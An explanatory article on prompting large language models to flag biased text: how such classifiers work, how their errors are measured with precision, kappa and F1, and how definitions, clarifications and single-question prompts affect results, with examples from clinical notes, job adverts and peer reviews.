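# Using large language models to flag biased text: single-question prompts, worked examples and the reliability of yes/no answers

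## What an LLM bias classifier is and how its errors are counted

An LLM bias classifier is a large language model prompted to say whether a text shows a specified kind of bias. Researchers use these classifiers to search collections too large for people to read in full, such as hospital notes, news articles, reviews of scientific papers or chatbot answers. The classifier answers yes or no for each text. A "yes" is called a flag, whether or not it is right. Much of the work in using these classifiers is finding out how many flags are wrong and how many biased texts the classifier missed.

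An LLM bias classifier flags bias in the text it is given. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) surveys the social biases of the models themselves, but these matter for a classifier only where they distort its flags. What counts as bias depends on the user. One may look for stereotypes about a social group, another for phrases that blame patients for their illness. Each kind of bias that gets its own question is called a theme.

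### From a language model to a classifier

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate what comes next in a sequence. It processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For any input, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It produces a reply by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating the calculation. The prompt is the user's input, usually instructions and the material they apply to.

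Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare classification by a language model with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression multiplies each of a few predictors by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Similarly, a language model computes thousands of features from the input, combines them into a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

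Now suppose that the prompt contains a job advert, a question about it and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The next token is then the label. If s(yes) and s(no) are the scores of the two permitted answers, and all other tokens are ruled out, the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(no) − s(yes)))

which is the formula of logistic regression. A model that answers at once, and always gives its more probable answer, flags the advert whenever s(yes) is the larger score.

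This procedure does not alter the model, so a user can move to another theme by changing the question. But the output is the most probable continuation, which may not be the correct label, and Fang and colleagues warn that small changes in phrasing or settings can change it. Companies that host models may also replace them without notice. A smaller problem is that a model may reply with a paragraph when the user wanted one word, so most users restrict the reply to a fixed format, a technique called structured output.

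### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompts

Before LLMs could be prompted to find biased texts, the simplest method was to search for particular words. Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models*, describe how this is done for Dutch job adverts, using a "forbidden list" of terms such as "male". Each term has exceptions, so an advert containing "male" is not flagged if it also contains "female". Inspectors then check the flagged adverts by hand.

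Most of what word lists find is harmless. An employer is not allowed to ask for a male prison guard but can say that the guard will work with male prisoners, and "we are a young company" describes the company. When five experts from two Dutch labour agencies labelled 5,947 sentences containing gender terms, they strongly suspected discrimination in only 28.8% of them. The share ranged from 10.9% for "boy" to 60.7% for "female". Word lists also miss any wording their compilers did not think of. Much of the earlier evidence on biased language in medical records nevertheless came from word-list searches, according to *Using large language models to promote health equity* (2023), which proposes language models as a replacement.

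The alternative was to train a classifier on texts that people had labelled. Vethman and colleagues trained classifiers on 70% of their sentences and tested them on the rest. The best one used BERT, an earlier language model that needs further training for each task. It could find 80% of the discriminatory sentences, with three quarters of its flags correct. It also found discriminatory wording that was not on the list. The researchers reviewed the 100 sentences it scored as most suspicious among those without any listed term, and judged 37 of them discriminatory, mostly because of job titles that ended in "-man" or appeared only in the female form.

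Others applied machine learning to stereotypes that can't be identified from a single word. Padhee and Swygert (2021), in *Exploring Language Patterns in a Medical Licensure Exam Item Bank*, trained a prediction algorithm on clusters of similar exam questions to look for stereotyped descriptions of patients. *Machine Learning and Perceived Age Stereotypes in Job Ads* reports an attempt to measure how closely the language of job adverts resembles ageist stereotypes from industrial psychology. In an experiment, participants perceived language as ageist when it scored close to those stereotypes.

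Training a classifier requires labelled texts, often thousands of them, and medical notes must be labelled by people with clinical expertise. Prompting reduced this labelling work. Researchers were already prompting language models about social bias in 2021. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, a study of political messages on social media, Törnberg (2024) argued that written instructions make large sets of training data unnecessary. A prompt may contain no worked examples (zero-shot prompting) or a few texts with their correct answers (few-shot prompting).

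*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) compares classifiers using 5,043 sentences from hospital discharge summaries. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier flags unbiased text or misses biased text. The best zero-shot model scored 0.858, the best model with 32 labelled examples scored 0.901, and a classifier trained on 3,543 labelled sentences scored 0.931. The last step is a small gain for more than a hundred times as many labels. However, the sentences came from a search for suspicious words, which had already narrowed down the text the models had to classify.

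Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models for addiction care*, found a wider gap when they looked for stigmatizing language about addiction in whole intensive-care notes. Keyword search scored 0.680, a model with guidance in its prompt scored 0.890, and the same model scored 0.970 after training on labelled notes. They then tested only notes that contained a suspicious term, which was sometimes innocent, as in a "junky" cough. Keyword search fell to 0.340, the prompted model to 0.690, and the trained model to 0.896.

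So prompting made it easy to start on a new theme, but it did not make training obsolete. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, a 2026 paper on clinical notes, recommends training in its title. It is less clear how far this advice holds for the strongest current models, since both comparisons above used open models from 2024.

### What people use them for

Much of the work has studied clinical notes, partly because their wording has consequences. Chen and colleagues cite research in which clinicians who read "substance abuser" were more inclined to blame the patient than those who read "person with substance use disorder". US rules in force since 2021 also give patients immediate, free online access to their notes. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two small models on 3,643 notes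 from a teaching hospital, varying the settings and whether examples were included.

*BAIT* (2026) tests six models on finding news passages that trigger cognitive biases in the reader, which is a different task from finding prejudice against a group. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines peer reviews in language technology. Its classifier receives a segment of a review, the full review, and the paper's title and abstract, then decides whether the segment shows bias for or against the paper because of the language it studies. The classifier can answer positive, negative or no bias, but the principle is the same as with two answers.

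The use of LLMs to flag bias in test questions is less developed. *Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development*, a guide for medical educators, recommends routinely auditing exam material written with AI for biases, such as showing heart disease mostly in male patients. In the closest large experiment, *Automated item evaluation*, Maeda and Lu (2026) trained models to predict which of 52,759 school test questions a testing programme had rejected for any reason. Their best model had particular trouble with questions rejected over bias, sensitivity or accessibility, which suggests that detecting bias alone may also be difficult.

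Developers and auditors also use language models to check the output of other language models for bias. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses four models to judge chatbot answers to 3,822 prompts designed to elicit stereotypes. When the researchers added surface noise to the same answers, the models' judgments shifted towards finding bias.

### The procedure from question to measurement

Suppose a labour inspectorate wants to search a large archive of job adverts for those that stereotype older workers. "Is this advert ageist?" is too vague, so the staff write a narrower question: "Does this advert imply that older people are less able to do the job? Answer yes or no." This is a single-question prompt. A prompt that covered age, gender and nationality together would be a stacked prompt.

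The staff then add contextual clarifications, which are sentences that define what does or does not count or supply facts the advert leaves out. For example, one clarification might be that a firm may describe itself as young without implying anything about applicants. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes a similar clarification in a prompt about medical advice. The question is whether a clinician recommends that the patient manage the problem at home, and the clarification is that a statement about prescribing medication belongs to a different category. The inspectorate may also include a few worked examples, each an advert with its correct answer.

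To find out whether the prompt works, the inspectorate needs reference labels, which are answers to the same question from people who have read the adverts. Fang and colleagues recommend that domain experts produce these under written guidelines, and that the prompt include none of the labelled texts used for testing. They also advise deciding beforehand what level of agreement would be good enough. If human annotators agree with one another only moderately, demanding near-perfect agreement from a model makes little sense.

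Next the staff run the prompt, compare its answers with the labels and read the cases where the two differ, because a score does not show why an error occurred. Fang and colleagues give an example from a task unrelated to bias, in which a model rated how specific students' study goals were on a scale from 0 to 2. The model scored seven of ten conversations too high. In its stated reasons, it gave credit for goals that were "measurable" and "actionable", which were not part of the question, so the prompt had not made clear what "specific" meant. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance, eventually rose from 0.222 with the early prompt to 0.894 after revision.

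*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports a similar round of corrections in a study of cognitive biases in comments written by covert AI agents. The model had wrongly flagged texts whose author pointed out a bias in someone else. The researchers added explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria and a few examples, then measured again.

However, they measured again on the same sample of 400 texts, and scores obtained that way probably run high, partly because a prompt revised to fix particular errors will do well on the texts that contained them. Luck can also raise the score of the prompt that comes out on top. If the inspectorate writes ten equally good prompts, their scores on any limited set of adverts will differ by chance, and the highest score is likely to owe something to good luck that will not carry over to new adverts.

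Fang and colleagues divide the labelled texts into three parts: 10–20% for drafting and revising prompts, 40–60% for choosing among the finished prompts, and 20–30% for a single final measurement.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the inspectorate has settled on a prompt and runs it on 1,000 new adverts. According to the reference labels, 100 of them imply that older people are less able to do the job, so the prevalence of this bias is 10%. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 biased adverts and 45 of the 900 unbiased ones.

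| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Every common measure of error comes from these four counts. The measures differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate: share of biased texts not flagged | 10 / 100 | 10% |
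| False positive rate: share of unbiased texts flagged | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Precision: share of flagged texts that are biased | 90 / 135 | 67% |
| False omission rate: share of unflagged texts that are biased | 10 / 865 | 1.2% |
| Accuracy: share of all texts with the right answer | (90 + 855) / 1,000 | 94.5% |

In this example, one flag in three is wrong even though the false positive rate is 5%. That rate applies to the 900 unbiased adverts, so it produces 45 false flags, compared with 90 correct ones. An inspector about to open the flagged adverts needs to know the precision, while someone who wants to know how much bias remains among the unopened adverts needs the false omission rate.

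Many papers report the complements of the two error rates. Recall, sensitivity and true positive rate are names for the share of biased texts that the classifier flags, here 90%. Specificity, or true negative rate, is the share of unbiased texts that it does not flag, here 95%. Maeda and Lu give a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.81 for their test questions, so the false negative rate is 36% and the false positive rate is 19%.

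Accuracy is the least informative figure when bias is rare. A classifier that answered "no" to every advert would be right 90% of the time and would find nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement one would expect from the labelling rates alone. The experts call 10% of the adverts biased and the classifier flags 13.5%. If the two sets of answers had no connection, both would be "yes" for 0.10 × 0.135 = 1.35% of adverts and both "no" for 0.90 × 0.865 = 77.85%, which makes 79.2% agreement by chance. The actual agreement is 94.5%, so

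kappa = (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.153 / 0.208 ≈ 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is the score of the classifier that always answers "no". Kappa is also problematic for rare themes, and a fairly high value can hide errors that are mostly of one kind. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model judged whether 300 machine-generated passages attributed particular diagnoses to a patient. It agreed with a human annotator on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. It missed no positive cases, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong.

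### F1 and its averages

Many studies of bias classifiers report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one of them alone. In terms of the table,

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

which for the job adverts is 180 / (180 + 45 + 10), or about 0.77. The 855 true negatives play no part in it.

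Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of several classes. For a yes/no question, these are the F1 for the biased adverts and the F1 for the unbiased ones, which treats "no" as the answer to be found. The F1 for the unbiased adverts is 1,710 / (1,710 + 45 + 10), or about 0.97, so the macro F1 is about 0.87. The same classifier would score 0.77 in a paper that reports F1 for the biased class and 0.87 in one that reports the macro average. The scores from Sethi and colleagues are macro averages, so they are not comparable with a single-class F1 from another paper.

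Studies with several themes may instead use a micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts from all themes before applying the formula, so common themes count more. In *BAIT*, the best model reached a micro F1 of 0.685 with ten worked examples, not far below the 0.745 that the two human annotators scored against each other.

No version of F1 shows which kind of error a classifier makes. A second classifier that flagged 67 of the 100 biased adverts and only 8 of the unbiased ones would also have an F1 of 0.77, but it would miss 33 biased adverts where the original missed 10. An inspectorate might have good reason to prefer either. Real classifiers also differ in which error they tend to make. The medical model above made only false positives, whereas in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly missed bias that the annotators had found, often where a remark about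 language stood next to legitimate criticism of method.

F1 also depends on how common the bias is in the test set. Sethi and colleagues ran their trained classifier on 288,130 notes from a second hospital system, of which 2,072 (0.72%) were labeled "stigmatizing". Its macro F1 was 0.759, compared with 0.978 on a balanced set of 2,072 stigmatizing notes and 2,072 others. The full collection had about 286,000 notes without that label, so even a very low false positive rate could produce about as many false flags as correct ones.

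## Saying what counts as bias: definitions, exclusions and context

An LLM bias classifier's measured error rate depends on the reference labels, which depend on what the annotators took "biased" to mean. Two careful readers can disagree about the same text if one considers what the author meant and the other considers how readers will take it. So "Is this text biased?" has no fixed answer until the user specifies the group or theme, the standard that a text must breach, how much text gets a single answer, and which facts the annotator or model may use.

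### What the user has to settle

Defining the bias to look for takes more than naming a group. The prompt in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* concerns the human languages that a paper studies, so it excludes programming languages and remarks about a paper's cultural or geographical scope. The researchers also decided to count undeserved praise as bias.

It is harder to choose the standard for judging bias, which can be the author's intent, the text's likely effect on a reader, or a stated norm such as a law or a style guide. People who accuse someone of bias often have intent in mind, but a reader has to guess at it. The likely effect depends on who is reading. A stated norm is the easiest to apply consistently, although people can still argue about whether it is a good one.

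*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions of hate speech, collected from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, into 14 elements. All the definitions name a target and some kind of harmful content, but only some mention implicit hate or the consequences for society. The paper's own basic definition uses an intent standard, referring to "malevolent intentions". The paper advises against defining hate speech as an attack on protected groups. Which groups are protected varies with law and culture, so someone would still have to define them.

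The amount of text being labelled matters because one sentence can contain more than one evaluation. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had students label sentences from TED talks by whether, and how, they evaluate something. When a speaker said that biologists get "furious" at a claim for which there is "absolutely" no evidence yet, one student labelled the emotion in the first half of the sentence and the other labelled the second half. The guidelines also did not say whether implied judgments count, so one student read "We have knowledge" as praise while another read it as a statement of fact. Agreement on whether a sentence evaluated anything at all averaged only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha. Tiredness and limited English contributed to this, but the researchers also recommend having annotators mark the words behind each label and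 stating in the guidelines whether implied meaning counts. Both steps would also help when annotators are asked about bias.

The same text can get a different answer depending on what information is available to whoever judges it. An annotator may see one sentence, the whole document, or material from outside it as well. If annotators see more than the model does, some of the model's apparent errors may come from missing information.

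### Three hard cases

A newspaper column that quotes a politician's slur in order to condemn it is not biased against the targeted group if bias is defined by intent, but it might be if bias is defined by likely effect, since the slur may hurt some readers whatever the context. The column would also violate a style guide that bans slurs even in quotations. If the classifier receives only the sentence with the quotation, its input may not include the condemnation.

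Linguists distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that the language models of the time failed to make this distinction, and so classed posts objecting to hate speech or misinformation as examples of it. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors.

A true statistic about a group can also be hard to classify, because its effect depends on where it appears. Imagine that workers over 60 in some industry take more sick leave than younger ones. A report on workplace health that prints the figure does not stereotype anyone. A recruitment guide that prints it next to advice on shortlisting invites employers to judge each applicant by an average. Someone who thinks accurate statements cannot be biased will flag neither text, while someone concerned with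 the effect on applicants will flag the guide. Whoever writes the question has to specify whether an accurate statement can count as biased. If it cannot, the annotator or model also needs the correct figure, because the text alone cannot confirm it.

In clinical notes, clinicians use the much-disputed word "noncompliant" for a patient who does not follow treatment. The word can be neutral, but it can also imply that the patient is to blame for something caused by cost or illness. Annotators labelled the hospital sentences used by Chen and colleagues according to whether each one, read in context, portrayed the patient's behaviour negatively. They excluded neutral descriptions and sentences that acknowledged an obstacle or showed empathy. By this standard, a note that a patient was "noncompliant" because he could not afford the tablets is probably acceptable. Annotators using these rules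 agreed very closely, with an average kappa above 0.9. However, they saw at most 15 tokens on either side of the sentence, so they would have missed an explanation given a paragraph earlier.

A standard based on effect could count the same note as biased even if the clinician who wrote it meant nothing by the word, because this standard considers what later readers will think. Chen and colleagues cite research in which physicians who read notes with stigmatizing language formed more negative attitudes towards the patient and treated pain less aggressively. A phrase can reach many later readers because clinicians type only 18% of inpatient progress notes and import or copy most of the rest.

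### Bias that appears only in a comparison

Some bias is visible only when texts are compared. Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2025), in *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias*, asked a chatbot which of two people, a grandfather and a grandson, did not value equal rights. They then swapped the two and asked again. Each time, the chatbot picked the person the description pointed to and gave the same reason. But it stated its conclusion about the grandfather as fact and qualified its conclusion about the grandson with "it appears that".

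The researchers first tried to score each answer separately for its certainty, its reasoning and several other features. The raters needed long training and still agreed poorly, so the researchers replaced the scheme with one question about each pair: "Does the LLM answer equivalently when the names are reversed?" Bias here means unequal treatment across a pair of texts.

A classifier that reads one text at a time cannot apply this standard. The user can put two texts in the prompt and ask whether they treat the two people alike, but the texts must differ only in the person described. Such pairs are easy to produce when a chatbot writes the texts. An employer's reference letters or a newspaper's crime reports don't come in such pairs, so the user has to compare groups of texts that also differ in other ways.

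### Four kinds of clarification

Human annotators rarely rely on written guidelines alone, because they can also talk to one another and to the people who wrote the guidelines, while a model has only the prompt. In *Scaling hermeneutics* (Dunivin, 2025), GPT-4, a leading model in early 2024, classified newspaper passages about the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois. The category "Academic Repute" was for passages in which an academic brought him up. The human coders understood this, but GPT-4 kept interpreting the name as his standing as an academic. Renaming the category "Out of the Mouth of Academics" worked better. For passages about his activism, adding that it could be "either explicitly noted or clearly implied through context" raised kappa from 0.73 to 0.81.

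Contextual clarifications in a bias prompt specify what counts as bias. They can be definitions, exclusions, edge-case rules or background facts. The effect of each can be shown with the labour inspectorate's question about job adverts: "Does this advert imply that older people are less able to do the job? Answer yes or no."

The staff disagree about adverts asking for "digital natives" because they have different ideas of what it means to imply something. They add a definition: "Answer yes if a typical applicant over 50 would conclude that the employer doubts their ability, whether the advert states this or only suggests it. The employer's intention does not matter." This definition specifies whose reading counts, makes effect rather than intent the test, and covers implied meaning.

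It also catches too much. The staff had decided to allow the phrase "a young company", but it might well make an applicant of 55 feel unwelcome. So they write an exclusion: "Do not count descriptions of the firm or its present staff, or ageist phrases that the advert quotes in order to reject them." The second half covers an employer who writes that nobody is "too old to code". But an exclusion can cause misses. An advert that seeks someone to "keep up with our young team" describes the present staff, so a model that applies the exclusion literally will let it through.

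Other adverts are borderline, such as those that accept no more than five years' experience. Only some of these should be flagged, and an edge-case rule specifies which: "If the advert sets an upper limit on experience, answer yes only if it presents longer experience as a drawback in doing the work. Answer no if the limit reflects the pay or grade of the post."

Finally, suppose an advert states that applicants must be under 27 but doesn't explain that the law sets this limit. No rule about wording would reveal the reason, so the staff supply it as a background fact: "This post belongs to a training scheme that by law accepts only people under 27." The other three clarifications are the same for every advert, but someone has to look this one up and include it with the adverts it concerns.

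Melis and colleagues built hate-speech definitions from interchangeable parts, keeping the wording of each part constant, and tested them on three small and medium-sized open models with three collections of 3,901 texts. More detailed definitions mainly reduced misses in some cases and false flags in others, and the effect was not consistent across models or collections. After adding a clarification, the inspectorate should therefore count both misses and false flags again, even if the clarification was meant to reduce only one of them.

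### Peer reviews: when fairness depends on the paper

Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper tested its method only on Korean and asks for experiments in English. The request is unfair if the paper is about Korean word structure and claims nothing about other languages, but reasonable if the paper claims that its method works for any language. The reviewer's words may be identical in both cases, so the classifier needs facts about the paper.

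*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* presents LOBSTER, a collection of review segments on this problem, each usually a sentence or a clause. To find enough biased segments, the researchers had several language models search conference reviews with a rough early prompt, and kept the passages that the models consistently labeled biased. They then added unbiased passages covering a range of languages and types of paper. The collection has plenty of difficult cases because the early models wrongly flagged many passages as biased.

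At least three experts in language technology labelled each segment, with access to the full paper, the other reviews and the authors' replies. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa that allows for more than two annotators. The researchers dropped five segments that nobody could judge without more context, which left 529, of which 73 had negative bias, 17 had positive bias and 439 had none. In about 62% of the negative segments, the reviewer demanded that a paper cover more languages than it had claimed to. In others, reviewers played down the importance of work on a small language, questioned why anyone would study it, or treated English as the required test. An example of positive bias is "More work in low-resource languages is always good", which praises a paper regardless of what it did.

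The model received the paper's title and abstract and the full review. The researchers revised the prompt repeatedly to distinguish bias more clearly from criticism of method, add rules for edge cases and fix the output format. The final version contains all four kinds of clarification. Under its instructions, the model must first establish the paper's scope. If the paper claims to apply across languages, or does not clearly limit itself, requests for other languages are valid and the model stops there. If the paper is limited to particular languages, the model considers where the remark appears. A complaint listed among the weaknesses, or used to justify a low score, is a strong sign of bias, but a suggestion for future work that does not count against the paper is not. A politely worded remark can still be biased, and one of the study's examples of negative bias begins "It would be better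 if the scope of the paper is larger".

The researchers gave the same prompt to six models. Macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for negative, positive and no bias, ranged from 63.9 for Llama 4 Maverick to 87.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 scored 78.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.0. DeepSeek V3.2 flagged so many segments that it classified only 79.5% correctly, whereas answering "no bias" every time would have been correct for 83%. So the models applied the same definition differently, even though it was detailed. The paper gives no scores for earlier versions of the prompt, so it is impossible to tell which revisions helped.

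The published scores imply that Gemini missed 16 of the 90 biased segments (18%) and wrongly flagged 18 of the 439 unbiased ones (4%). The paper describes these errors as mostly misses, but only the rate of misses was higher, as there were slightly more false flags in total.

To find out how much the facts about the paper contributed, the researchers ran Gemini again with more and less context.

| Context given to the model | Macro F1 |
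|---|---|
| Title, abstract and full review | 87.4 |
| Full review only | 83.2 |
| Review without the reviewer's summary of the paper | 84.8 |
| Full review with the title and abstract of a random other paper | 83.2 |
| Title, abstract, full review and full text of the paper (525 segments) | 80.3 |

Removing the title and abstract lowered the macro F1 by about four points, a surprisingly small drop if fairness depends on the paper's scope. The researchers suggest that reviews often reveal the scope themselves, for instance by praising a new Korean dataset. Gemini also seems to have relied mostly on the reviewer's wording, since its scores were almost the same with a random paper's abstract as with none. A model that strictly followed the instruction to establish the scope first should have done worse with the wrong abstract. The four-point difference is also uncertain, because with only 17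 positive segments a single changed answer can move the macro F1 by about a point.

The researchers ran Gemini on 15,645 reviews. It flagged 14.8% of the reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for papers on English. Some of this gap may follow from the definition. Papers on English often do not name the language they study, and under the prompt's first rule, a demand for more languages counts as unfair only if the paper clearly limits its scope. That rule is defensible, since open-ended claims give reviewers a reason to ask for more languages, but a different rule about unstated scope would probably have produced a different gap from the same reviews.

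### How much detail a prompt needs

Neither the LOBSTER study nor the hospital-sentence study varied how fully the prompt explained the categories while holding everything else constant. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) did this for categories unrelated to bias. It used three codebooks, the written instructions given to human annotators, from economics experiments. In one task, annotators had decided whether a chat message in a game about contributing to a common fund was a promise or empty talk. In the other two, they had rated how many steps of strategic reasoning a player's message showed, on a scale from game theory.

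The shortest prompt contained a one-line description of the categories. The longest contained the codebook's full text, typically 6 to 15 points per category on what to include and where the boundaries lay, along with the rules of the game and any relevant theory. The table shows the percentage of messages on which each model agreed with the human label, before and after the switch to the full text.

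| Task | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4-nano | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 → 74.2 | 60.9 → 64.3 | 70.5 → 66.2 | 64.1 → 63.3 |
| Strategic reasoning, voting game | 47.4 → 81.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 53.1 → 70.8 |
| Strategic reasoning, coordination games | 49.6 → 81.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 43.6 → 74.6 | 38.8 → 64.4 |

Adding detail to the prompt made a great difference for strategic reasoning and almost none for promises. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns what a promise is during training, but has to learn the levels of strategic reasoning, which are a technical scheme, from the prompt. Letting the model reason before it answered did not make up for missing instructions. With the one-line prompt for the voting game, it lowered GPT 5.4's agreement by 11.5 points.

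When the researchers also included the codebooks' worked examples, an alternative way to convey a category, GPT 5.4 agreed with the human labels on 82–88% of messages, depending on the task. The paper's conclusion gives this range for all four models, but agreement for the other three fell as low as 68%. The test was also fairly easy, because it contained only messages on which two annotators had agreed, and players in a game with fixed rules write about a narrow range of things.

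Definitions may help with some bias questions more than others. The LOBSTER rule about a paper's stated scope is closer to the technical scheme. Nobody could guess the rule from the word "bias", so spelling it out ought to help. "Ageist" is more like "promise", because a model has already learned a meaning for the word. The result for promises suggests that a page of definition may barely change the meaning the model uses. Including the inspectorate's definition in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it.

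### Whether long lists of rules do harm

Dunivin recommends brief task descriptions because, he argues, models follow them more faithfully. He also found that GPT-4 was more likely to obey a clause near the start of a definition, and that instructions to do something seemed to work better than prohibitions. On that evidence, ending a prompt with a long list of things not to flag is poor design.

But Dunivin's own revisions mostly made his definitions longer, and agreement with the human labels rose for all six categories he revised. For passages about Du Bois's activism, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.81 over all his revisions, although he measured the gains on the same 111 passages that had guided the changes. One of the longest new definitions, for activists who invoked Du Bois, only raised kappa from 0.21 to 0.30, so a long definition was not always enough to bring the model's labels close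 to the human ones.

There is better evidence that extra material harms small models. In the voting game, the two smaller models that Çelebi and Penczynski tested did best with full category definitions and little or no background about the game and the theory. GPT 5.4 was much less sensitive. The researchers saw no significant change when they lengthened its codebooks by 50–275% with relevant elaboration, and the same amount of irrelevant text had no effect either. Too much material can still harm a strong model. Gemini scored seven points lower on LOBSTER when it was given the full text of each paper, and the researchers in that study think the relevant remarks got buried. But the full text added many pages of background, and a list of rules is far shorter.

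None of these experiments counted misses and false flags at each step as a list of rules about bias grew longer, so the evidence against long lists is indirect. A more ordinary risk is that a new rule is wrong for texts its author did not consider. Dunivin found that some revisions corrected the passages that had prompted them but introduced errors in passages that GPT-4 had previously classified correctly. To notice such errors, the inspectorate would have to run the revised prompt on all its labelled development adverts, including those previously classified correctly.

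## Asking about one theme per prompt

The labour inspectorate's question about older workers covers one theme. Suppose the staff also want to find adverts that stereotype people by gender, nationality, disability or any of six other themes. They could put all ten questions in one stacked prompt, or run ten single-question prompts on every advert. The second method turns K themes into K separate yes/no questions about the same text, and the model answers each one without seeing the others or its own earlier answers.

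Some researchers ask about one theme per prompt, and others stack several themes in one prompt. *Decoding News Bias* (2025) describes a stacked prompt that gave GPT-4o mini definitions of several kinds of news bias and an example of how to format the answers. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), Pipal, Vogel and colleagues report that social scientists nearly always put one text and one question in each prompt, and argue that this costs them far too much.

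### Reasons for and against separate questions

The simplest reason to ask about one theme per prompt is to avoid compound questions. If the inspectorate asks "Does this advert stereotype people by age, gender or nationality?", a yes does not show which theme the model found. A stacked prompt, which covers several themes, can also avoid this problem by asking for a separate answer on each one.

A better reason for using separate prompts is that the questions cannot affect one another. In a stacked prompt, the model writes its answers in sequence, and each answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Rewording the question about nationality can therefore change the answers about age. If the inspectorate adds an eleventh theme to a stacked prompt, it has to measure the errors on the first ten again. With separate prompts, the false positive and false negative rates measured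 for the first ten still hold, as long as the model and the kind of advert stay the same.

Separate questions may also reduce halo effects, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of other qualities. Psychologists documented this in human raters a century ago. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite halo effects as a reason to have a model judge one criterion at a time. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work on essay scoring and instruction following in which models' ratings tended to be closer to human judgments when each criterion had a separate call.

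The last argument for single-question prompts is that they reduce the risk of formatting errors. A stacked prompt usually asks for a list in a structured format such as JSON, and a missing bracket or answer can make the list unreadable to the program that collects the results. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) could not get one of their small models to produce such lists reliably, so they tested it only on single questions. The argument is weaker for larger models. When Pipal and colleagues asked for lists of labels covering up to 1,000 tweets, six of their eight models never returned more than 1.5% unreadable output.

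Asking about one theme per prompt requires more calls to the model. Checking 100,000 adverts for ten themes takes a million calls with separate prompts, compared with 100,000 if each prompt asks about all ten themes.

Separate prompts also provide no check that the answers are consistent. If one question asks whether an advert favours younger applicants and another asks whether it favours older ones, both may get a yes. The staff can write a program to catch such contradictions, but someone still has to decide which answer to believe. Themes can also overlap. An advert that discourages "young mothers" from applying might count under age, gender or family status. If the inspectorate wants to count each phrase once, under the theme that fits best, a single prompt has to list all the themes.

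### Prefix caching

Asking the questions separately takes less computation than processing every prompt from scratch, because most of each prompt is the same. A language model's calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words need the same calculations up to the point where they differ. Prefix caching stores the results for the shared part and reuses them.

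Suppose the general instructions take 200 tokens, an advert 1,000 and each question 50. Ten separate prompts contain 12,500 tokens in total. With prefix caching, the model processes the instructions and the advert only once, followed by the ten questions, for a total of 1,700 tokens. This works only if the question comes last, because if it comes before the advert, the prompts differ from that point on and the model has to process the advert ten times.

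Langner and colleagues timed three prompt orders on Gemma3-1B, a small Google model with about a billion parameters. Putting the theme before the text was much slower than putting it after, and putting it at the very end was fastest. The order made no significant difference to F1. However, their questions named an emotion without defining it. A bias question may come with a page of contextual clarifications, and how well a model applies them might depend on whether they come before or after a long text.

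The researchers also compared how long separate questions and a stacked prompt took to run. Separate questions were faster for short texts, but the advantage shrank as the texts grew from 300 towards 8,000 tokens. This is surprising, since a longer text gives separate questions more shared work to reuse. They suspect that the cache was too small to hold many long texts at once.

When the instructions are much longer than the texts, a different order makes more sense. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) used instructions of about 517 tokens to label tweets that averaged 19 tokens. In a case like this, the user can put the full instructions for one theme before each tweet and run all the tweets before moving to the next theme. The model then reuses the instructions instead of the text.

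### Emotions in Polish texts

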